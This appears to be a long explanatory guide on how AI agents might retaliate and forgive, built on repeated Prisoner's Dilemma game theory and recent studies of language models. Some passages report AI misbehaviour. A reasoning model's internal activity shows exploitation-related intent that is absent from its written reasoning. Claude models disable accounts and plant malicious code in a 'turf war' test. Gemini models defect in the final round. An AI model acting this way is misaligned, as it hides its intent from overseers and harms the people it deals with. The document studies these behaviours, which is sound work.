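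The players chose to give an average of 7.6 coins out of 10 when there were no errors, and between 4.6 and 5.5 when there were. With errors, they also rated their partner as less generous and more selfish. They thought less of their partner even in the group where the computer altered only the players' own gifts and the partner just matched what it received.

When the program gave back one coin more than it had received, errors no longer had a significant effect on how much people gave. Computer tournaments also favor generosity. In *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991), tit-for-tat did rather poorly in a Prisoner's Dilemma with errors, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did well. Kollock (1993), whom Van Lange and colleagues cite, also found that generous versions of tit-for-tat coped better with errors than the strict one. But according to *Uncertainty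 and the Evolution of Cooperation*, players who can't observe each other perfectly face a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. An agent that excuses more accidents also lets an exploiter pass off more defections as accidents.

### When a wrong belief sticks

An agent can reach the right explanation and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each 30 rounds long, against five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defecting. It could see the last ten rounds but not which strategy it was facing. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence in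 turn and asked the model which strategy it thought it faced and what it would do.

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The probability it gave to cooperating, which was the best move, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% afterwards. Reasoning improved its play against the other four strategies.

As mutual defections accumulated in the record, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for the strategy that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds that it ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one round, it had settled on tit-for-tat, but changed its mind within a few sentences of reviewing one of its own earlier defections. Its confidence grew as the game went on, whether or not it was right, so it rarely dropped a wrong belief.

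Tit-for-tat never defects first, and these games had no accidental defections. Every time this opponent defected, it was copying a defection by the model, so the model was blaming the opponent for a conflict the model had started.

Part of the problem was the record the model saw, which covered only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, that record looks the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat or always defecting. A complete record would have shown that the opponent cooperated until the model defected. The model could also have tested the opponent by cooperating once. It would have scored 0 instead of 1 in that round, but only a tit-for-tat opponent would have cooperated in the next.

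Someone supervising the model might not have noticed its suspicion. The researchers also found that in about 74% of rounds, its internal activity contained words related to exploitation that never appeared in its written reasoning.

This evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model playing against simple programs. More capable models may be better at recognising tit-for-tat, and a real counterpart can explain its actions. The result identifies a mistake to test for, but doesn't show how often current agents make it.

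### Spotting a liar without distrusting everyone

Much of what an agent knows about a dispute comes from other agents, and some of them may be lying. Anthropic tested whether its models notice. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict what honest scouts said. The researchers never told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

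The listener was compared with two baselines. A naive policy averaged every scout's reports, while an ideal policy ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the ideal. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

A second experiment shows why making agents more suspicious could backfire. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that pointed to the right one. To choose correctly, agents had to share what only they knew, and the others had to believe them over the apparent consensus.

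Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the problem was in sharing the facts and believing them.

More suspicion would help an agent deal with the lying scout, but it would also make the agent even less likely to believe the lone agent with the decisive fact. More trust would do the opposite. Blanket suspicion also distorts how an agent judges a grievance. In the earlier example, where 10% of counterparts were exploiters, an agent should be 57% sure of exploitation after a single defection. If it assumed that 30% were exploiters, it would be 84% sure.

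Trust therefore has to depend on both the source and the claim. Anthropic concluded that all its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but that they didn't tend to act on this without prompting. A developer could start by telling agents that some reports may be false, which the listener in the scout test had to work out for itself. An agent can also keep a record of which sources have proved reliable, and check whether reports that agree are independent. If three agents accuse Bob's agent of deleting the fix, but all three are relying on the same message, Alice's agent should treat their reports as one accusation. If a fourth agent says that Bob's agent was working from an old copy and gives the version number, Alice's agent should look up the number.

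## Choose a rule for retaliating and forgiving

An agent can rarely be sure why its counterpart defected, but it still has to choose its next move. If it follows a consistent rule, the counterpart can learn the rule and gain a reason to cooperate. Game theorists have compared such rules for more than forty years, mostly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where retaliating only means declining to cooperate in a later round. If two agents have agreed to test their changes against each other's work, retaliating would mean skipping the tests once. None of this research supports retaliating by deleting the other agent's files, because the game has no such move.

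### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The first tournament had fourteen entries. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 or 0 points per round. Tit-for-tat, the shortest program, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with the highest average score.

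Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported on a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could learn from the results of the first. This time the players didn't know when a game would end, and tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat won even though it can't outscore its opponent in any single game, since it defects only after the opponent has. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses by 199 points to 204. But two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each, while two constant defectors earn 200 each. In a field split equally between the two programs, tit-for-tat would average about 400 points a game and constant defection 202. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* lists four principles behind tit-for-tat's success: avoid envy, be nice (never defect first), reciprocate,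 and keep it simple.

Tit-for-tat's victories depended on the payoffs, the design of the tournament and the definition of success, so they don't prove that it is the best rule. If Axelrod had counted games won instead of points, tit-for-tat would have scored zero.

The tournament results also depended on which programs entered. A more patient rule, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row. Axelrod worked out that it would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, where it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited patient opponents. One of them, called Tester, defected at the start. If the opponent retaliated, Tester backed down and played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it soon began defecting every other round.

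No rule can be best against every opponent. The best reply to a constant defector is to defect from the start, but that is a terrible way to open against a player that never forgives, and a player has to make its first move before it knows which it is facing. The Max Planck Institute also points out that the first tournament tested only 14 strategies, compared with 195 in a recent study. For AI agents, the most important limitation is probably that every program's chosen move was carried out correctly and seen accurately by its opponent.

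### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Retaliation can deter another agent only if the two are likely to deal with each other again. If each round has a probability w of being followed by another, the relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

The harshest rule is grim trigger, which cooperates until the counterpart defects and then defects forever. Defecting against it gains 2 points once but loses 2 in every later round, so steady cooperation is at least as good when

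w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Tit-for-tat is easier to take advantage of, because it goes back to cooperating. A player can defect once, cooperate while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then start again. It earns 5 and 0 in those two rounds, when it could have earned 3 and 3. It gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Cheating this way doesn't pay when

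w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

So grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the players expect at least two rounds in total, and tit-for-tat if they expect at least three. Even then, two players that each expect the other to defect will keep defecting however long the relationship lasts, since neither can gain by cooperating alone.

The thresholds also change with the payoffs. If defecting alone earned 4 points instead of 5, both would fall to 1/3. A developer can therefore support cooperation by making defection less tempting. For example, agents gain less by skipping their own tests if the codebase automatically tests every change.

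Suppose two agents both play tit-for-tat, and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they will take turns defecting, and the retaliating agent will earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If it forgives the defection, it will earn 3 in every round. Retaliating earns it 2 more points now but 3 fewer in the next round, so it does better to forgive whenever w is above 2/3. The threat of retaliation deters cheating in exactly the same relationships, so whenever the threat works, carrying it out against an honest tit-for-tat player is a mistake.

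An AI agent also needs to consider who on the other side will remember. If the copy that defected has shut down and left no notes, retaliation can't teach it anything. Its replacement will see an apparently unprovoked defection and may retaliate in turn. But the counterpart's principal may still be around and keep records, in which case the agent's relationship with the principal is what matters.

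### What accidents do to tit-for-tat

When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperating. The first then copies that defection, and the two keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead them both to defect every round.

Over a long enough game, each of the four possible outcomes comes up a quarter of the time. The average payoff per round is therefore

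(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Two players choosing at random would do equally well. The long-run average is the same for any error rate between 0 and 100%, because rarer errors start feuds less often but also end them less often.

The error rate determines how quickly cooperation decays. If each player errs 5% of the time, their expected payoff falls to about 2.57 by the tenth round and 2.37 by the twentieth. If they err 1% of the time, it is still 2.9 in the tenth round and falls to 2.58 only by the fiftieth. Tit-for-tat is therefore a reasonable choice for a short series of dealings in which mistakes are rare, but a poor one for two coding agents that will share a repository for months and make hundreds of changes.

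### Rules that recover from accidents

Generous tit-for-tat plays tit-for-tat but lets each defection pass with a fixed probability, g. The larger g is, the sooner feuds end, but a player that forgives too much invites cheating. The usual formula sets g as high as it can go without making defection profitable:

g = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)).

Each part rules out one way of cheating in a long relationship. A player that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points, but loses 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. Its expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is at least as large as the gain if g is at most 1/3. A player that defects in every round gets 5 points when the other forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4g. This is no better than the 3 points from cooperating if g is at most 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so with these payoffs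 an agent should forgive one defection in three.

If both players follow this rule, an accidental defection leads to retaliation with probability 2/3. That leads to another with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is

2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2.

A third of accidents cause no retaliation, and only about 13% lead to five or more. When errors occur 5% of the time, two generous players average 2.86 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. When errors occur 1% of the time, the generous players average 2.97.

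The limit on generosity is lower in a shorter relationship, because the counterpart may be gone before anyone can retaliate. If w is the chance of another round, the limit falls from 1/3 to 1 − 2/(3w). That is about a quarter when the players expect ten rounds, a sixth when they expect five, and zero when they expect three.

In 1996, the philosopher Patrick Grim described simulations by Nowak and Sigmund in which strategies spread through a population according to how well they scored. When players made errors, generous tit-for-tat eventually prevailed over strict tit-for-tat.

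Contrite tit-for-tat ends feuds by having the player at fault accept its punishment. A player loses its good standing if it defects without provocation, and regains it by cooperating. If Alice's agent defects by accident, Bob's agent retaliates once. Alice's agent is at fault, so it cooperates instead of retaliating in turn, and both then go back to cooperating.

*The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) reports that this rule is as good as tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors, and much better at overcoming mistaken actions when both players use it. But it is vulnerable to mistaken perceptions. Suppose Bob's agent wrongly records a defection by Alice's agent. Bob's agent retaliates and considers itself justified. Alice's agent knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too. Each now thinks the other is at fault, and they take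 turns defecting just as two tit-for-tat players would. Two agents should therefore rely on contrition only if they share a log that both trust.

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. After one accidental defection, two players using this rule both defect for one round, get 1 point each, and return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, the rule keeps switching back to cooperation, which gives the defector 5 points each time.

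The table compares the rules using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The accident column assumes that both players use the same rule and make no further errors. The last two columns give a cheater's long-run average per round. The benchmark is the 3 points per round it could earn by cooperating.

| Rule | What follows one accidental defection | Points the pair loses | Cheater's average if it always defects | Cheater's average if it defects every other round |
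|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns retaliating until the next error | 1 per round, indefinitely | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | Two retaliations on average | 3 on average | 2.33 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round in which both defect | 5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No retaliation | 1 | 1 | 4 |

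Tit-for-two-tats handles accidents best but is by far the easiest to exploit. A cheater that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points per round, while its victim averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random, so a cheater can't time its defections to escape retaliation. An agent therefore has good reason not to announce that it forgives every first offence, particularly where counterparts can return under new names and commit another first offence.

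*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors. Contrition was even better once the others had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without exposing the player to exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. An agent can't assume that an unfamiliar counterpart knows how to show contrition, so generosity is the safer starting point.

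### What works among people

Simulated players follow their rules exactly, whereas *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people cope with errors. In the experiment, 384 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main conditions, the computer reversed one in eight moves. Players learned when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

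A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the condition. When the partner gained 8, players let a first defection pass 42% of the time without errors, 77% with one error in 16 moves and 66% with one in eight. Players were also more willing to resume cooperation after retaliating when there were errors, doing so 19% of the time without errors, 47% with one in 16 and 32% with one in eight. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

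Most of this patience came from waiting for a second or third defection rather than from forgiving at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. The researchers found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift.

They then estimated how much various rules would earn, on average, in a game against the mix of strategies that the participants had used. These are the results with one error in eight moves:

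| Rule | Points per game when cooperation gives the partner 3 | Points per game when it gives the partner 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 25.36 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |

When cooperation was valuable, tit-for-two-tats did best of these rules, but tit-for-tat earned only about 2% less. The games averaged only eight rounds, so feuds had little time to reduce its earnings. Grim trigger earned 19% less than tit-for-two-tats because it stopped cooperating permanently after the first accidental defection. In a short relationship, an agent may therefore lose very little by retaliating slightly too readily, but it can lose a lot by never forgiving.

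When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, the ranking almost reversed. Always defecting was then the only equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, and 29% of participants appeared to do it. The main problem in such a setting is that cooperation is worth too little, with errors this frequent, for any retaliation to sustain it, rather than how forgiving the players are.

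The experiment also suggests that errors can discourage cheating. One version of grim trigger ends cooperation permanently, but only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. A player could defect once against this rule without punishment if there were no errors, but when errors are possible, an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation. For the condition where partners gained 8, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that two players using this rule would have no reason to deviate if the error rate was between about 3% and 28%.

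FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. Still, the participants were people playing for small sums, so the experiment is better evidence about which rules work when moves often go wrong than about what an AI agent will do.

### How much forgiveness an exploiter can use

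An agent that always cooperates never starts or prolongs a feud. But it earns nothing against a constant defector, which takes 5 points every round, and the agent's principal bears the loss. In the experiment, unconditional cooperation did well when most other players were cooperative but lost points otherwise, so it works only if other players deter defectors.

A more sophisticated exploiter cooperates just enough to give its victim a reason to keep cooperating. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) describes strategies, explored by Press and Dyson, that let a player enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs whatever the other player does. Some of these, called extortion strategies, guarantee that the extortioner's surplus exceeds its counterpart's by a fixed percentage. The surplus is what a player earns above the 1 point from mutual defection.

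For example, a player can make its own surplus three times its counterpart's by choosing its next move according to these probabilities:

| Last round (extortioner, counterpart) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Its surplus minus three times the counterpart's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
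| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game, the changes in that column average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column averages zero too. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore exactly three times its counterpart's.

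The counterpart maximizes its own score by cooperating every time. It then averages 1.91 points, while the extortioner averages 3.73. If it defects every time, both get 1. An agent that learns only which moves raise its own score will end up accepting the smaller share.

A patient agent might also mistake extortion for noise, because this extortioner defects only about 15% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. An extortioner keeps coming out ahead, while accidents should hurt both sides about equally over time. It also never cooperates after a round in which both defected, while an honest player sometimes does so to restore cooperation. An agent should therefore keep a running total of how much each side has gained from the supposed accidents.

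A counterpart that recognises extortion has some leverage, because the extortioner loses three points for every point the counterpart gives up by refusing to cooperate. People seem willing to use this leverage. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired people with either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them.

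*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion withstands attempts to discipline it when players get a bonus for being more competitive. Extortion can also earn more than generosity if the game is long enough and people know that their opponent is a program. AI agents could easily face both situations, for instance when selling to people in a market that rewards the top seller. Withholding cooperation changes an extortioner's behaviour only if the extortioner can adapt. Withholding it from a fixed program just loses points for the agent's principal, so the agent should look for another counterpart if it can.

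The same mathematics also produces generous strategies, which take the larger share of any loss. One such strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after it alone defected, a quarter of the time after both defected, and an eighth of the time after only its counterpart defected. Over a long game, its average score falls short of 3 points a round by exactly twice as much as its counterpart's does. The counterpart can do no better than to cooperate fully, which earns both players 3. If it always defects, it averages only 1.89.

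When this generous player meets the extortioner, it loses by 1.4 points to 2.2. But a player still earns more by being generous, whichever type it meets. Against an extortioner, it earns 1.4 points by being generous and 1 by extorting, and against a generous player, it earns 3 by being generous and 2.2 by extorting. In simulations of evolving populations, generous strategies can displace extortioners in all but the smallest groups. In a population of one generous player and one extortioner, the extortioner would score higher because the generous player would have no other generous players to meet.

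This makes generosity a good default for a developer whose agents will deal with many others, including copies of themselves. It is less clearly good for a principal with one important counterpart. If that counterpart is an extortioner, the principal may lose and have no other dealings to make up the loss.

### Matching the rule to the dispute

Agents often know much more about each other than the players in these games do. In the error-prone category of a 2005 Prisoner's Dilemma competition, the most successful program that didn't rely on accomplices learned its opponent's habits from its past moves. When the opponent departed from those habits, the program treated the change as a probable accident unless it persisted. An agent with a long log of its dealings with another agent can do something similar, and should have less need to forgive at fixed odds as the log grows.

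Until then, it can choose a rule based on how often things go wrong, how long the relationship is likely to last, and what it knows about the counterpart. The numbers in the table are based on payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent should be less generous if the temptation to defect is higher or cooperation is less valuable.

| Errors | Expected length of the relationship | Counterpart | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
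| Any rate | Fewer than three dealings, or nobody on the other side will remember | Any | Don't retaliate as a deterrent; rely on safeguards set up in advance |
| Rare, around 1% | Three to ten dealings | Unknown | Tit-for-tat |
| Frequent, around 5% or more | Five dealings or more | Unknown or probably honest | Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving about a sixth of defections if it expects five dealings, a quarter if it expects ten, and never more than a third |
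| Rare | Dozens of dealings or more | Unknown or probably honest | Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving up to a third of defections |
| Any rate, with a shared log that shows who slipped | Three dealings or more | Accepts retaliation for its own slips | Contrite tit-for-tat |
| Frequent | Long | Known, with a good record | Tit-for-two-tats, unless defections start to come every other round |
| Any rate | Long | Keeps defecting, or keeps gaining from "accidents" | Strict tit-for-tat until the pattern stops |

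## Know how forgiving current models are

A developer can tell an agent to follow any of these rules, but the underlying model already has tendencies. Some models respond to a defection much as tit-for-tat would, while others defect whatever their counterpart does. These tendencies need different corrections, so it makes sense to measure them first.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials of 38 games. Ten of the games tested cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three games in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included that number. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. Nine frontier models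 played only the fixed programs, once in each combination.

### After cooperation and after defection

Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated when its counterpart had cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperated when its counterpart had just defected. The second figure is the model's forgiveness rate. Strict tit-for-tat would score 100% and 0%, and a constant defector would score 0% on both. Generous tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs and a long relationship, would score 100% and 33%.

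| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
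| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

Strict reciprocators return cooperation more than 60% of the time and forgive less than 10% of defections. Ten of the 25 models fit this description, including all the Claude models. Grudge-holders also return cooperation but forgive less than 3% of defections. Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate, whatever their counterpart does. Llama 3.3 70B is the only anti-reciprocator. It is more likely to cooperate after its counterpart defects, so a counterpart could exploit it by defecting. The remaining eight models reciprocate less consistently.

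No model came close to generous tit-for-tat. Ministral 14B, the most forgiving, cooperated after 24.1% of defections. But it returned cooperation only 48.3% of the time, which looks more like inconsistency than generosity.

A low forgiveness rate matters more when a model also defects now and then for no obvious reason. Suppose two agents respond to each other at Opus 4.6's rates. In the long run, each cooperates with a probability x that satisfies

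x = 0.928x + 0.045(1 − x),

which gives x ≈ 0.38. They start with cooperation, but about 7% of cooperative moves meet with a defection, and they rarely forgive one, so they end up defecting most of the time. If they forgave a third of defections and changed nothing else, they would cooperate 82% of the time. Real copies of Opus 4.6 might do better than this, because the measured rates mix several games and include play against hostile programs. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer of a reciprocating model should work on forgiveness before anything else.

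A model that defects regardless of what its counterpart does needs a different correction. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates even when its counterpart is cooperating, so making it more forgiving would not fix its main problem.

### How much the forgiveness rates prove

The evidence doesn't fully support the label "grudge-holder." Affonso compares these models to grim trigger, which never forgives. But tit-for-tat also has a forgiveness rate of zero, and it returns to cooperation as soon as its counterpart does. Rates based only on the previous round and averaged over many opponents can't distinguish the two strategies. That would require a counterpart that defects once and then cooperates steadily. Gemini 3 Flash reciprocated cooperation 83.6% of the time, so it may well be closer to tit-for-tat than to grim trigger.

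The differences between the types can also be small. Opus 4.6 faced 179 defections and forgave about eight of them, while Gemini 3 Pro faced 181 and forgave about five. A difference of three decisions is too small to show that one model is more forgiving than the other. GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5% of defections, which makes it a grudge-holder by Affonso's own definition, yet the study lists it as a strict reciprocator. The evidence of a difference is much stronger for the cheaper models. Claude Haiku 4.5 forgave about 5% of 2,370 defections, while Gemini 3 Flash forgave 0.3% of 1,875.

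A low forgiveness rate is also not necessarily a fault in these games. There were no accidental moves, and some opponents defected every time, so forgiving them would only have lost the model points. The rate also includes cases where a model cooperates after a defection it provoked itself, which is closer to contrition than forgiveness.

Gemini's clearest weakness is that it stops cooperating in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in round nine and in none in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30.4% to none. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a known final round, and Opus 4.6 did so 56.9% of the time. A counterpart that judges Gemini 3 Pro by the first nine rounds will therefore trust it too much in the tenth, when it is too late to retaliate. Safeguards such as holding back payment until delivery would protect against this small version of last-mile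 betrayal better than any rule for retaliating.

Good conduct in these games also doesn't guarantee restraint elsewhere. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 play almost like tit-for-tat when the worst they can do is defect for a round, but both did badly in Anthropic's turf war, where they could disable accounts and plant malicious code.

### How the habits change between versions

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal. This early result is often repeated, but it describes one old model. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini forgave 18.3% of defections, among the highest rates, but the next versions forgave less often. GPT-4.1 Mini forgave 5.6% and GPT-5 Mini 2.8%.

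Overall cooperation in OpenAI's Mini models fell as well, from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have had an agent that cooperated an eighth as often. In the larger models, cooperation fell and then rose, from 53.7% in GPT-4.1 to 23.0% in GPT-5.3 and 48.4% in GPT-5.4.

Google's Flash models became more cooperative and less forgiving at the same time:

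| Model | Overall cooperation | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |

A developer who tracked only overall cooperation would have seen steady improvement and missed the change in how the model responds to a counterpart's lapse in cooperation. The trend may not have lasted, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

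Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones cooperated about 70% of the time and the two versions of Haiku 4.5 about 40%. Affonso suggests that more capable models may cooperate more, but the two groups faced different opponents. Haiku played against other cheap models, several of which almost always defect, and about half of its choices came just after a defection, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less when its opponents defect more, so some of the gap probably comes from the opponents.

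Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. But cooperation varies so much between versions that testing the version an agent will run on is much more reliable than judging by its developer. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are already older than several in the turf war.

### Tournaments, with and without accidents

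Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments against classic programs, with the better scorers multiplying after each phase. They describe Claude as the most forgiving because it would restore cooperation even after an opponent had exploited it. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and did badly as a result against hostile opponents.

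The models were small and are now old. They included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and, in only one of the tournaments, Claude 3 Haiku. Describing OpenAI's models as trusting would be badly wrong for GPT-5 Mini. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) likewise describes models as generous but ready to retaliate, but doesn't identify which models were tested.

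Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked the models to explain each move. In a game against generous tit-for-tat, Gemini defected in the fourth round, partly because its opponent had "defected twice and cooperated once". Generous tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and defects only in response to a defection, so Gemini must have defected in both of the first two rounds. It was treating retaliation for its own defections as evidence against its opponent. The small DeepSeek model that mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector made much the same error.

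These tournaments didn't include accidental defections, which are the main reason to be forgiving. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) included them. Four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each wrote complete strategies in advance with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes, in response to three styles of prompt. The strategies played games of 1,000 rounds, and in half of the conditions each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Zúñiga Bolívar used the scores to simulate populations of 12 players in which successful players multiplied until all the players had the same attitude, and ran each simulation 500 times.

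When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, accidents made an aggressive takeover more likely for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the plainest prompt, aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 24% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini. When GPT-5.4 Mini had revised its own strategies, cooperative takeovers fell from 70% to 42%.

This fits what accidents do to tit-for-tat. They start feuds that reduce what cooperative players earn, so an aggressive strategy is at less of a disadvantage. The models evidently didn't write cooperative strategies that recover well enough to keep their advantage. But writing a strategy in advance isn't the same as responding to a betrayal in the middle of a task, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily these models forgive.

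### The memory curse

In most of these games, a model could see the full history, which rarely exceeded a few dozen rounds. An agent that works with the same counterpart for months accumulates a much longer record. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a longer record affects cooperation, using seven open models, four games and up to 500 rounds per game.

Each game was between copies of the same model. The models could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination three times. In the prompt, they told the models to maximize their long-run total and said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 300, 200, 100 and 0 points. With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one half, so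 the models had good reason to cooperate.

The other three games set up a similar conflict between individual and shared gain. In the Public Goods Game, three players choose whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half before they divide it equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the player who claims less earns a bonus at the other's expense. Liu and colleagues' version of the Trust Game resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with a bigger reward for defecting alone.

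With no history at all, most models cooperated little, since they had nothing to reciprocate. Seeing a round or two usually helped a great deal. Beyond that, a longer history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are some of the results:

| Model and game | Cooperation when it sees 2 rounds | Cooperation when it sees 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
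| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 96.9% | 85.3% |
| The other five models, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Trust Game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Public Goods Game | 82.6% | 45.8% |

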